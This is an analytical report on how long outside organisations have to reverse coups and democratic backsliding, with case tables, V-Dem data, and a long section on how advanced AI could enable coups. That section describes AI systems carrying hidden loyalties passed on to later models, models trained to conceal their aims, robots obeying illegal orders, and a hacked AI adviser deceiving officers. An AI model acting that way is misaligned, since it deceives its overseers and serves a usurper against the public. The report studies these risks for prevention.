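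Talon asked Nigeria for help, and by evening Nigerian aircraft had struck the base twice. ECOWAS ordered troops from Ghana, Ivory Coast, Nigeria and Sierra Leone to Benin the same day. The legal basis for the deployment was a 1999 protocol on conflict prevention and peacekeeping, according to PRNigeria's *NAF Sustains Operations in Republic of Benin Following Failed Coup Attempt*. African Business' *Nigeria flexes muscles with Benin coup intervention* (2025) calls this the first military intervention under that protocol to stop a coup.

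Obasi's *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria* credits the intervention with helping to defeat the plotters and calls it ECOWAS's firmest action since The Gambia. The commander of Benin's guard gave his own troops most of the credit, saying in AFP's *French special forces helped Benin after attempted coup* (2025) that French soldiers had joined the final sweep "after the Beninese army had done the job". In AFP's *Benin president says bulk of military not behind failed coup* (2025), President Talon said that no significant part of the army had joined the coup, and that he had asked for the air strikes because his own weapons would have caused more damage.

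Both men had reason to make the army look loyal, but the order of events supports their account. The mutineers had already lost at the residence when they declared victory on television, and nearby units could see that the claim was false. The air strikes came too late to explain why the first attack failed, but they probably prevented a siege during which other officers might have reconsidered their loyalty.

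The intervention was also legally simpler than most, because President Talon was still free and could ask for it. The elected government it saved had grown more authoritarian under him, and the main opposition party could not take part in the coming presidential election.

### Niger, and reversals by force

When soldiers overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum of Niger in July 2023, ECOWAS threatened to restore him by force but never did. The African Union did not back the threat, and according to Obasi, Nigeria's efforts failed because of divisions at home and in the region. Any officer in Niger considering whether to abandon the coup therefore had good reason to doubt that foreign troops would come.

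A united threat in the first few days might have changed such officers' minds, but there is no way to tell. Unlike the soldiers in Benin, Niger's had already captured their president, and foreign troops would have had to fight their way in. The case shows that an early threat achieves little if its targets do not believe it, but it does not show how long outsiders had to reverse the coup.

An invasion can reverse a coup long after officers have accepted a new ruler. Soldiers overthrew Jean-Bertrand Aristide of Haiti in September 1991, and a US-led operation helped return him to office in 1994. In Sierra Leone, ECOWAS forces restored President Ahmad Tejan Kabbah in March 1998, about ten months after a coup. When outsiders have a stronger army, how long a coup can be reversed depends less on how secure the new rulers are than on how long other governments are willing to pay for an invasion.

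### How long backsliding stays reversible

The best data come from the V-Dem Institute, whose researchers study "autocratization", meaning any marked loss of democracy, whether through backsliding, a coup or an invasion. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) covers 1900 to 2022 and uses yearly scores from 0 to 1 for the quality of elections and the political freedoms that support them. It includes declines of at least 0.10 and counts them as reversed if a recovery of at least 0.10 began within five years of the end of the decline.

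Countries reversed 98 of the 204 completed declines, or 48%. The share was 42% before the mid-1990s and 70% afterwards. Nord's later count, which runs to 2023, gives 102 reversals in 198 episodes, or 52%.

In reversed episodes, the score fell for an average of 2.9 years, stayed low for 2.4 and then rose for 3.7, so recovery began a little over five years after the decline did. In 93% of these episodes, the final score was about as high as the original one or higher. The seven exceptions had declined for 5.6 years on average, which suggests that long declines are harder to undo, though seven cases are too few to be sure.

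These averages do not directly estimate how long backsliding can still be reversed. They cover only declines that countries reversed, and they mix slow backsliding with coups and wartime occupations, which lower a score much faster. Denmark under German occupation is in the same group as North Macedonia, whose episode ran from 2005 to 2019. The five-year rule also excludes late recoveries, such as Argentina's return to democracy after the military dictatorship of 1976 to 1983, which began six years after the decline ended.

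Nord and Lindberg (2025) studied only declines that began in democracies and found 99 between 1900 and 2023. Democracy broke down in about 80% of them. Countries still reversed 46% of the 99 declines after a breakdown, on average within five years of the start of the decline. A decline can therefore be reversed even after democracy is lost, although preventing the loss is clearly better.

Recovery may not last either. Nord and colleagues opened their 2024 study with Zambia, where the opposition's election victory in 2021 had begun to restore lost freedoms. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues) uses Zambia to illustrate how fragile such recoveries can be. By its count, only 18 countries were becoming more democratic in 2025, and ten of them were recovering from an earlier decline.

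Declines can also be much faster than the average. The 2026 report calls the speed of the 2025 decline in the United States unprecedented in modern history. The country's score for how far the legislature constrains the president fell by a third in a year, though its scores for elections remained stable.

An outside body that needs three years to act will often be too late to prevent the damage. The Article 7 cases against Poland and Hungary both opened late, though voters eventually removed both governments. A slow organization may therefore do more good by helping keep the next election competitive than by judging what a government has already done. It can also support the recovery, which usually takes longer than the decline.

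The V-Dem studies describe episodes without testing their causes, so the high rate of reversal doesn't show that outside pressure works. Nord and Lindberg think international pressure mattered in many reversals, alongside mass protest, a united opposition and the courts. Outsiders can also prevent a reversal. Nord and colleagues suggest that reversals were rarer during the Cold War partly because foreign powers supported friendly dictators.

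### Decision times beside the windows

In the table below, speed is "decisive" if a later response would probably have failed, and "irrelevant" if acting somewhat earlier or later would probably have made no difference. "At least" marks a window whose length is known only from when the reversal happened.

Speed probably decided the outcome in only two of the cases, Guatemala in 1993 and the attempt to retire Poland's Supreme Court judges in 2018. In both, outsiders acted before the people and institutions they needed had adapted to the change. Guatemala's officers had not yet chosen a side, and the Polish government had not yet filled the judges' posts. A similar Hungarian purge could no longer be reversed when the Court of Justice ruled against it ten months after the law took effect.

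| Case | Outside response, and time after the seizure | Estimated window | Was speed decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benin, 2025 | Nigerian air strikes and an ECOWAS deployment, same day | At least several hours | Unknown; local troops had already won the main fight |
| Venezuela, 2002 | OAS condemnation, 1 day | At least 2 days | Irrelevant; loyal soldiers restored the president |
| Guatemala, 1993 | US aid cut, within 4 days | At least 6 days | Probably decisive |
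| Burkina Faso, 2015 | African Union suspension, within days | At least 7 days | Probably irrelevant; the regular army forced the reversal |
| The Gambia, 2016–17 | ECOWAS authorization of force, 8 days | At least 43 days, with troops | Irrelevant; ECOWAS had a month to spare |
| Niger, 2023 | African Union suspension, 19 to 27 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| Honduras, 2009 | OAS suspension, 6 or 7 days | At most 7 months, when the president's term ended | Probably irrelevant |
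| Sierra Leone, 1997–98 | Restoration by ECOWAS troops, about 10 months | At least 10 months, with troops | Irrelevant |
| Haiti, 1991–94 | Restoration by US-led troops, about 3 years | At least 3 years, with troops | Irrelevant |
| Poland's Supreme Court, 2018 | Court of Justice order, 107 days after the forced retirements took effect | At least 107 days; probably less than 10 months | Probably decisive |
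| Poland, 2015–23 | Article 7 case opened after 2 years 1 month; no finding | At least 8 years, through elections | Unknown |
| Hungary, 2010–26 | Article 7 case opened after 8 years 3 months; no finding | At least 16 years, through elections | Unknown |

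## How would AI assistance change the time available?

Many of the failed seizures of power collapsed because people the new rulers needed refused to cooperate. Guatemala's officers abandoned President Serrano in 1993, and Burkina Faso's regular army turned on the presidential guard in 2015. A ruler who could replace such people with AI systems would have less to fear from a refusal, so outsiders would probably have less time to act.

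### How AI could help someone seize power

The fullest account of this danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Forethought is a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They think the people most likely to try are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies or government projects that build the most advanced AI. They identify three risk factors, which would affect different intervals.

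| Risk factor | What it means | What it would change most |
|---|---|---|
| AI workforces loyal to one leader | AI systems obey one person in jobs where soldiers, officials or workers might have refused | Reversal window and effect time |
| Secret loyalties | AI systems appear to serve an institution but work for someone else | Recognition |
| Exclusive access | A few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy | Recognition and reversal window |

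An army could end up loyal to one leader without anyone planning a coup. In one Forethought scenario, a military confronting a rival power buys robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't decide which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots obey some illegal orders. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, Davidson said it might be legal under current US law to program military robots simply to follow the president's instructions.

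Secret loyalties would probably start inside an AI company, where the chief executive could tell AI researchers to make the next generation of systems loyal to him. Those systems would pass the loyalty on to their successors, some of which might eventually control weapons. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, though in April 2025 Forethought considered this deception basic and easy to discover.

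Plotters with exclusive access to advanced AI could hack into an army's autonomous weapons or build their own in secret. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that controlling 10% of an automated military could be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing during the crisis.

### How close are such systems?

Forethought says this argument depends on AI well beyond the systems of April 2025. Such AI would surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Forethought notes that many researchers and industry leaders thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

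AI has since become much better at hacking. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks and could find and exploit software flaws by itself. The essay argues that such models make it possible for smaller groups to cause serious political disruption.

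AI that is skilled at hacking is still far from being an army of loyal machines. Loyal AI workforces and secret loyalties matter most once governments and armies rely on AI for essential work, and buying and fielding weapons usually takes longer than releasing a model. Exclusive access is the most immediate risk factor because it only requires a company or agency to keep its best model to itself.

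### Recognition and decision

A plot that involves fewer people is less likely to be revealed. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 1% chance of revealing it. The chance that *n* people all keep quiet is then 0.99 to the power *n*. With 500 people, the plot stays secret less than 1% of the time, with 50 people about 60% of the time, and with five people about 95%. Real conspirators watch and influence each other, so these figures aren't realistic, but they illustrate how much easier a plot could be to keep secret if machines replaced people.

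AI could also help a leader take power by steps that look legal or that opponents cannot trace. In another Forethought scenario, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency and keeps the best systems for himself. He uses them to win elections, watch the population and find grounds for prosecuting his opponents. He then stages a cyberattack that appears to come from abroad and uses it to justify emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, nobody can stop him, and an ambassador would struggle to identify the day he seized power.

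Hungary is already a small example of a government introducing an AI tool by law. In March 2025 its parliament took two days to pass a bill restricting the right of assembly, and the government used the new law to ban Budapest's Pride march. According to eucrim, a journal of European criminal law, the authorities can now use facial recognition on anyone suspected of a petty offence, including taking part in a banned assembly. Leading members of the European Parliament condemned the restrictions and told ministers to stop stalling the Article 7 case. Facial recognition is a modest technology by Forethought's standards, but police can use it to identify people in a crowd without an officer who knows their faces.

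AI would probably do little to slow organizations' votes, but it could make more seizures of power the kind that organizations handle worst. The African Union, for example, usually punishes coups but not constitutional manipulation. If AI makes it easier to take power by legal steps than by military force, the average response will get slower even if no organization changes its procedures.

A coup with autonomous weapons would be easy to recognize once it began, but the important decisions might have come months earlier, when the army accepted the weapons and someone chose whose orders they would follow. In that case, there would be almost no time to reverse the coup once it became visible, and an organization that waited for an overt seizure of power would always respond too late. The Peace and Security Council might be able to respond earlier because it can act on a mere threat to constitutional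 order, but few ambassadors would be willing to argue that a weapons purchase was such a threat.

### The reversal window

Coup leaders have usually needed cooperation well beyond the army. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson gave the example of Ghana, where so many parts of society were unhappy with military rule that the soldiers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government. Ghana could not function without those people, but a ruler with sufficiently capable AI might be able to replace them.

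AI would also change the first days of a coup. Singh found that officers choose sides by guessing what other officers will do, and outside threats can influence those guesses. If one person controlled the weapons through AI, a foreign government would have no officers to persuade. Even in an army of human soldiers, AI might make it easier to rush officers into joining a coup. Forethought describes plotters who hack an AI adviser that most officers use and tell all of them at once that the coup has broad support. Such a bluff once required a radio station and several hours, but could then work in minutes.

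*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control of nuclear weapons was necessary to avoid a nuclear war, and questions whether military AI could allow the same kind of human disobedience. Commanders will face pressure to replace human operators with machines that are faster and possibly cheaper. The paper suggests that each country might be safer if it insisted that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. Such an agreement would also help preserve the reversal window, because it would leave someone in each army who could refuse an illegal order.

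AI could also make late reversals rarer. Haiti's elected president returned after three years, and Hungarian voters removed Orbán after 16. Rulers normally remain vulnerable because they age and their allies grow ambitious. Forethought warns that a ruler who took power with human help could later replace even his closest allies with loyal AI systems and use AI to pursue his goals far into the future. This is the most speculative part of the argument, but it matters most to outsiders, because an organization that is too slow to use an early opportunity can recover only if it gets a later one.

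### Effect time

Sanctions mostly work through people inside the country, for example by leaving a ruler unable to pay the army or by angering workers enough to strike. Forethought expects that strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing once AI could do the strikers' jobs. A ruler who replaced soldiers and workers with machines would still need electricity and spare parts, but would not need to pay wages.

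*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, compares an automated state to one that relies on oil. A government that earns most of its income from oil depends less on its citizens' work, so it has less reason to look after them. The paper predicts the same for governments that rely on AI taxes. It overstates the comparison by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of the two Gulf states. Their rulers can afford to be generous but still give citizens little say in government.

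Oil states also show that this kind of rule is vulnerable when a government depends on a single export, because foreigners can stop buying it. A state that sold AI services abroad would face the same risk. AI could therefore weaken strikes while making some trade sanctions more effective. Effect time would grow most in a country that could both automate its workforce and earn its money at home.

### A worked example

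The decision times in the example below are real, but all other figures are invented, so the results are only illustrative. For a coup, the example contrasts the two days the African Union took to suspend Guinea-Bissau in 2025 with the 27 days it took to announce Niger's suspension in 2023. In both cases, another 40 days is assumed for the suspension to be carried out and take effect.

The backsliding example compares an eight-year procedure with the 232 days the European Union took to suspend budget money for Hungary. Hungary's Article 7 case has been open for roughly eight years without producing a binding measure, but the example treats the case as if it had just produced one. Both responses then need another year. The example counts from the day the organization opens its case, as if backsliding began that day.

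| Illustrative case | Reversal window | Slower response | Faster response | Does speed matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | 180 days | 67 days, in time | 42 days, in time | No |
| Coup | 60 days | 67 days, too late | 42 days, in time | Yes |
| Coup | 20 days | 67 days, too late | 42 days, too late | No |
| Backsliding | 16 years | 9 years, in time | About 1 year 8 months, in time | No, though acting earlier would limit the damage |
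| Backsliding | 5 years | 9 years, too late | About 1 year 8 months, in time | Yes |
| Backsliding | 1 year | 9 years, too late | About 1 year 8 months, too late | No |

A fast decision helps most when the window after a coup is of medium length. If AI shortened the window from 180 days to 60, the African Union's speed would start to matter. If AI shortened it to 20 days, even an instant suspension would fail, because suspension takes 40 days to work. A fast decision could also fail if suspension took longer to work. With a 60-day window and 80 days for implementation and effect, a suspension decided in two days would take effect 22 days too late, and the African Union's members would gain more from finding a stronger measure than from voting faster.

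The real cases went worse than the example assumes. Guinea-Bissau's soldiers postponed the election they had promised for December 2026, saying that the technical, material and financial conditions were not in place, according to ABC News. On 5 December 2026, 374 days after the coup, they were still in power despite the suspension. The Peace and Security Council had taken two days to decide on the suspension, about 0.5% of that time.

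Hungary's figures also make the procedure look faster than it was, because the count starts with the European Parliament's request in 2018. If it started with Orbán's return to office, the total would be more than 17 years, which is longer than he governed. An eight-year procedure is useful only against a ruler who keeps holding elections he can lose. In Hungary, there was still time to act because voters could still remove Orbán, and turnout in April 2026 was higher than at any election since 1990, according to eucrim.

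### The case that little will change

Outsiders will probably have about as much time to respond as before, because no ruler can yet govern without people. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1, but accepts that matching people at every physical task will need significant technological progress. Until then, rulers will need people to make arrests, guard prisons and repair power lines, and those people can refuse.

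AI also creates new kinds of dependence. Data centres use a lot of electricity, are in known locations and run on chips that most countries import. A ruler who replaced 100,000 soldiers with machines would have fewer people to fear, but would depend much more on a few suppliers and engineers, any one of whom might do more damage than a disloyal colonel.

Governments will also still need trade and credit. Péter Magyar spent part of his first month as Hungary's prime minister visiting Brussels, Germany and France to improve relations, according to The Jordan Times' *Hungary seeks Irish help to end EU censure proceedings*. A government that wants frozen money back has a reason to listen to outsiders, no matter how many of its clerks it has replaced with AI.

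Institutions may adapt faster than plotters. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that AI could improve record-keeping and coordination and reduce corruption, which would make a state harder to capture. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent providers, that no one person command enough autonomous weapons for a coup, and that people be able to switch the weapons off remotely.

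Well-designed military AI might be safer than human soldiers. Most officers take into account which side is winning, but a machine that reliably refused illegal orders would not, so plotters would gain nothing by falsely claiming victory on television. Such a machine is hard to build because both sides in a constitutional crisis usually claim that the law supports them.

AI may also expose plots sooner. Forethought proposes that AI systems alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup, and that companies share records of who uses their AI and for what. A system that plotters relied on would have access to every instruction they gave it. Defenders can also get powerful tools first. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave companies such as Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase early access to its Mythos model so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers had similar models.

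Experience so far supports those who expect little change. As of early December 2026, no government is known to have fallen to an AI-enabled coup. Soldiers carried out all eleven of Africa's successful coups between 2020 and December 2025, according to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*. Orbán's party lost Hungary's 2026 election even though its government had facial recognition and accounts close to the party posted deepfakes.

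This record is good evidence about the AI tools that governments have used so far, and it suggests that the time available to respond to past coups is still a fair guide to the next one in the Sahel. It is much weaker evidence about loyal robot armies, because nobody has had one yet.

### What the disagreement turns on

How AI changes the time available depends largely on whether it helps officials do their jobs or replaces them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* uses this distinction to judge whether AI strengthens a bureaucracy, and says that leaders in a conflict might become more willing to give AI systems risky powers. Replacing a presidential guard with machines would remove nearly all the people in it who could stop a coup, while automating a ministry's paperwork would remove few.

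People also disagree about how widely the best AI will spread. Forethought expects access to become more concentrated as costs rise and AI begins to do the research. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* predicts that competitors, and eventually freely available models, will catch up with Mythos. Wider access would give more people dangerous tools, but it would also help parliaments, journalists and foreign governments notice a plot. The essay describes the same tension in Project Glasswing, which protects important systems but leaves a private company to decide who gets the protection.

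Recognition depends on whether auditors can find hidden loyalties in AI systems. Forethought accepts that detection methods will improve along with concealment methods. It worries most that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or will not see enough of how the company trained its systems. Both problems are partly legal and financial, so governments could act on them before anyone attempts a coup.

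Safeguards also have to be in place before the capabilities arrive, and a leader who is already seizing power may remove them. Forethought thinks safeguards would still help, because removing some of them would require several parties' consent, and because many leaders might try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity.

Even a successful AI-assisted seizure of power might not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a concentration of power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanence must explain why the available ways of reversing the concentration would fail. Forethought's explanation is fairly convincing for strikes and mutinies, because the ruler could use AI to replace the workers and soldiers involved. It is weaker for pressure from abroad, which comes from people the ruler cannot replace.

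The strength of foreign pressure would depend on how far ahead in AI the country was. In *AI-enabled coups*, an Alignment Forum discussion of the Forethought report, one commenter argues that such a coup requires very capable AI, so a country with a big lead would probably soon be strong enough to end the international race. The commenter concedes that the argument fails if the race is very tight.

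## What outside pressure could reach a seizure in a country that leads in AI?

Regional organizations have almost no leverage over the two countries that lead in AI. China belongs to none of the three organizations, and the United States belongs only to the OAS, which depends on US funding. Other governments control some AI inputs, such as chips and chipmaking machines. Withholding these would hurt a country that rents its AI from abroad much sooner than one that builds its own.

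A seizure in a leading country would also be more dangerous for everyone else. Forethought warns that very rapid AI progress could give one country dominance over all others, so the leaders of a successful coup there might effectively control the rest of the world.

### The membership gap

The United States has one vote in the OAS and no veto, so in theory two-thirds of the members could suspend it like any other state. But the organization depends on US money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization of American States* (2026), the United States owes 49.99% of the dues that cover the organization's running costs in 2026. The Trump administration paid about 63% of its dues for the 2025 financial year and asked Congress for nothing for 2027. The United States still has its vote, because under the OAS's founding treaty members don't lose their votes for failing to pay.

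The administration has also been reviewing whether to stay in the OAS. In June 2025 Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau suggested that the United States might leave unless the organization achieved more in crises such as those in Venezuela and Haiti. The OAS was not among the 66 international organizations and agreements that President Trump decided to leave in January 2026, but the review was still open in May. Suspension would therefore take away a seat that the American government had already considered giving up, and the OAS could lose half of its core budget.

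The OAS would also lack the Democratic Charter's usual enforcer, because the United States would be the accused. The OAS's human rights commission could still investigate, but it cannot make the US government cooperate. When the commission held hearings on lethal US strikes on boats allegedly carrying drugs, the administration replied in March 2026 that the commission had no authority to review them.

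China is not a member of any of the three organizations, so none of them can suspend it. The Communist Party already governs without competitive elections, so rules about democratic breakdown would not easily apply to a seizure there. Outsiders would first have to decide whether one group of unelected rulers replacing another was their concern. The United States and China can also each veto binding measures in the UN Security Council.

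### What other governments and companies could withhold

| Lever | Who holds it | Time to act | Effect on a country that imports its AI | Effect on the United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking equipment | Mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | Months or more, if several governments must agree | Limits growth, but existing chips keep working | The same, with a risk of retaliation |
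| Cloud services and AI models | Mostly American and Chinese companies | Minutes, once someone decides | Potentially severe | Almost none |
| Finance | Mainly the United States and Europe | Days | Severe if the state keeps its money abroad | Weak against the United States, costly against China |
| Recognition | Every government | Hours | Weak on its own | Weak on its own |

### Chips and the machines that make them

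Advanced AI runs on specialized chips that few companies can make. Clingendael's *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025) describes a supply chain built on American design, Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories. Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced ones. A government can stop exports of this technology by refusing a licence.

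Getting several governments to refuse together takes much longer. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, then pressed its allies to follow. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, by Dylan, a former official at the UK's AI Security Institute, traces the Dutch response. The Netherlands had controlled exports of ASML's best machines since 2019, but the company still sold China an older type that can make fairly advanced chips. The Dutch government agreed to limit those sales in January 2023, imposed controls in June and then licensed more shipments in September. It revoked licences for two of the models in January 2024, 15 months after the American controls. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

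Companies also found ways around the controls. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls* describes how the American chip designer Nvidia slowed the connections on one of its best chips so that it could keep selling a version to China. Chinese firms bought restricted goods through shell companies. The United States tightened its rules in October 2023 and December 2024. The controls may have slowed China, but in 2026 Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* still named it as one of the two countries with most of the world's advanced AI capacity.

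Whether Europe could put similar pressure on the United States is disputed. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) argue that ASML's machines give Europe "great leverage" in conflicts over chips. Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials who had negotiated the controls, and concluded that ASML alone gave the Dutch very little leverage. None of the Americans mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back. ASML makes its best machines under an American licence, with a light source from San Diego, so Washington could probably retaliate by halting their production.

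This evidence comes from a negotiation between allies about China. After a coup in Washington, European governments might accept losses they would not have considered in 2023. But the new American ruler might also be more ruthless. According to Dylan, President Biden's officials delayed using their strongest export powers mainly because they valued their alliances, and someone who had just overthrown the constitution might not value them.

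Even a complete cut-off of chip supplies would leave the ruler with the chips already in the country. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a leading AI model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Suppose a ruler has a million AI chips, loses 30% of the remaining stock each year to wear and needs 50,000 to run the systems that keep him in power. Without new supplies, he would have enough for more than eight years. A cut-off would limit his ability to train better models much sooner, so it might stop the country from getting further ahead, but it would do little to weaken his existing hold on power.

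China could put pressure on the United States by restricting exports of refined rare earths, which chips and data centres need. Just Security reports that China controls about 90% of the world's refining capacity and has already restricted exports. This gives China one of the strongest levers over an American usurper, but it has no obvious interest in restoring American democracy.

### Cloud services and AI models

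Many governments will rely on AI that foreign companies run in their own data centres. Canada, for example, has committed $2 billion to its own AI infrastructure, but Just Security notes that American cloud companies still operate key facilities. If a ruler replaced his intelligence analysts with AI from a foreign company, that company could cut off his access in minutes.

Deciding to do so takes longer. On 25 September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, seven weeks after newspapers reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Sometimes one person can decide. Just Security cites Elon Musk, who could influence the fighting in Ukraine by switching coverage from his satellite internet service, Starlink, on or off.

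A ruler who expected a cut-off could download one of the largest freely available AI models in advance and run it on a small cluster of his own. By Barnett's figures, the files for such a model take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. He could also change suppliers, as some African juntas turned to Russia and China when Western donors left. A cut-off would work best against a ruler who relied on one foreign company and had no time to switch.

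Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* points out that the United States and China, by contrast, own the hardware, software and data they need, and can largely compel their technology companies to cooperate. No foreign supplier could switch off an American ruler's AI. The companies' own engineers might refuse to run it, but outsiders could only encourage this domestic resistance, not order it.

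Forethought has also considered how middle powers, countries with some economic or military weight but no leading AI of their own, could keep some influence over the United States. It recommends that they build factories, robots and semiconductors, which would make them useful partners for a country with powerful AI. It also recommends that those with nuclear weapons keep the ability to strike back after an attack. The industries would take years to build, so they would help only if they existed before a seizure.

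### Money and recognition

Financial sanctions can be very fast. In February 2022 Western governments froze roughly half of the Russian central bank's reserves within four days of the invasion of Ukraine, though this did not stop the war. They could do the same to China, which also holds large reserves abroad, but China trades so much that the countries imposing the freeze would suffer badly themselves. The United States is much harder to sanction because so much of the world's trade and savings is in dollars. Dylan names finance among the areas where Washington could retaliate.

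Any government can refuse to recognize a new ruler on the first day. This can affect who controls embassies and foreign bank accounts, but it is more useful when there is a clear alternative ruler, as there was in The Gambia. Even then it may not be enough, since Maduro stayed in power in Venezuela even though many governments recognized Guaidó.

In a leading AI country, diplomatic recognition would probably matter most for its effect on people inside the country. If every ally still treated the old government as the lawful one, officers, judges and AI engineers would have one more reason to refuse the new ruler's orders, though that would help only while the ruler still needed them.

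### Proposals for acting sooner

An automatic trigger would impose a penalty as soon as a defined event happened, without a vote. Someone would still have to confirm the event, but deciding on the penalty would take almost no time. The Institute for Security Studies' *The AU prepares to wield the stick with more rigorous sanctions* argues that the African Union should specify when targeted sanctions begin, particularly against leaders who manipulate constitutions, though it does not propose making them automatic. A precise rule also makes it easier for plotters to see what to avoid. If closing the legislature triggers the penalty, a ruler can leave it open and ignore its votes.

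Because such seizures are rare, even an accurate trigger would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a one in 200 chance each year of a seizure in a leading AI country, and the trigger detects 95% of seizures but also goes off by mistake in 2% of years without one. It would go off correctly in about 0.5% of all years and by mistake in about 2%, so about four out of five alarms would be false. This might be acceptable if the trigger only called an emergency meeting, but not if it started a trade war with a nuclear power.

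Governments could instead agree on the sanctions in advance but still vote on whether to use them. This would mainly shorten implementation, because officials would already have the lists and licensing rules. Just Security proposes agreements to protect access to AI, modeled on the International Energy Agency, which industrial countries created after the 1973 oil crisis. The agency's members must hold emergency reserves and act together when supplies are disrupted. A pact like the agency's could also help countries that a usurper punished for imposing sanctions.

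The danger is that the target would prepare too. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips, and China's purchases of lithography machines in 2023 suggest he is right. Governments might also be tempted to use a ready-made sanctions package in an ordinary trade dispute.

A permanent monitor would mainly speed up recognition. The African Union created a sanctions committee under its Peace and Security Council in 2009. Partly because some member states opposed it, the committee had never operated by May 2022, when the Union decided to activate it. The Institute for Security Studies wanted it to have a permanent staff unit and a monitoring group to assess cases before the Union imposed sanctions and check compliance before it lifted them.

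In a leading AI country, monitors would have to watch AI developers as well as parliaments and courts. Forethought proposes that allied countries be among those who receive developers' records where possible, and that allies ideally help oversee any centralized national AI project. Such monitors might discover months before a seizure that an army's weapons obeyed one person. But the monitors could also be spies, and Barnett thinks governments may refuse to include military data centres in any inspection scheme.

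Shared control of AI development could prevent a small group from gaining exclusive access, and could allow more time to reverse a seizure if one still happened. One of Forethought's models for such an arrangement is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against others without each other's consent. The precedent is discouraging because the agreement did not bind the United States, the stronger partner, for long. Congress restricted the sharing of atomic secrets in 1946, and Britain gave up its say over the bomb's use in 1948.

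Broader plans would also need rivals to agree. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that an international AI agency or monopoly would face some of the same obstacles as past proposals for international control of atomic energy. A key question is whether states would accept enough monitoring to show that everyone was complying.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training. MIRI, the research institute where Barnett works, mainly wants to prevent the creation of AI that humans cannot control. It argues that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter countries that stayed outside. But if someone seized power in either leading country, they would control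 one of the coalition's two main enforcers.

Rules built into AI chips might be harder for a new ruler to escape. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could enforce rules about the chip's use. A group of states could hold the power to change those rules. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a country that made its own chips could still leave the arrangement by producing ordinary ones, but only gradually, which would give other countries time to react. Early versions may be less secure, and the scheme would not cover ordinary chips already in use.

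### The risk of coercion

Governments could use any of these forms of pressure against an elected government as well as one that seized power. Just Security defines "AI coercion" as using or withholding AI systems, networks and hardware to influence another country. It warns that a few companies can withdraw access at will, and that their home governments may force them to serve foreign policy.

Kellerman writes in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that Nvidia has confirmed its chips can collect and send location data, and that Europeans fear a US requirement for tracking in AI chips could lead to a "kill switch". An American president could use such a switch to disable a junta's data centres or an ally's, and anyone who seized power in Washington would gain control of it.

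One reply is that several states could share control so that none could act alone. In the invented example below, each state decides independently and supports using the lever in 80% of real seizures and in 10% of disputes where using it would be an abuse.

| Who must agree | Lever used in a real seizure | Lever abused in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| One state alone | 80% | 10% |
| Any 4 of 7 states | 97% | 0.3% |
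| Any 5 of 7 states | 85% | 0.02% |
| All 7 states | 21% | Almost never |

Requiring four or five of the seven votes works better than relying on one state, but requiring all seven makes the lever nearly useless. Article 7 has the same problem. Real governments would do less well than the example suggests, because they influence one another. The leading country's allies might all hesitate after a real seizure, and a group of its rivals might abuse the lever together.

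It is also unclear why a leading country would give others this power. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests one reason is that a country with a strong army that is falling behind in AI may be tempted to use force while it still can, and a guaranteed say over AI would make it less desperate. Forethought adds that even powerful leaders should want protection against coups, since they cannot be sure who would carry one out. Both arguments are less persuasive once one country is far ahead.

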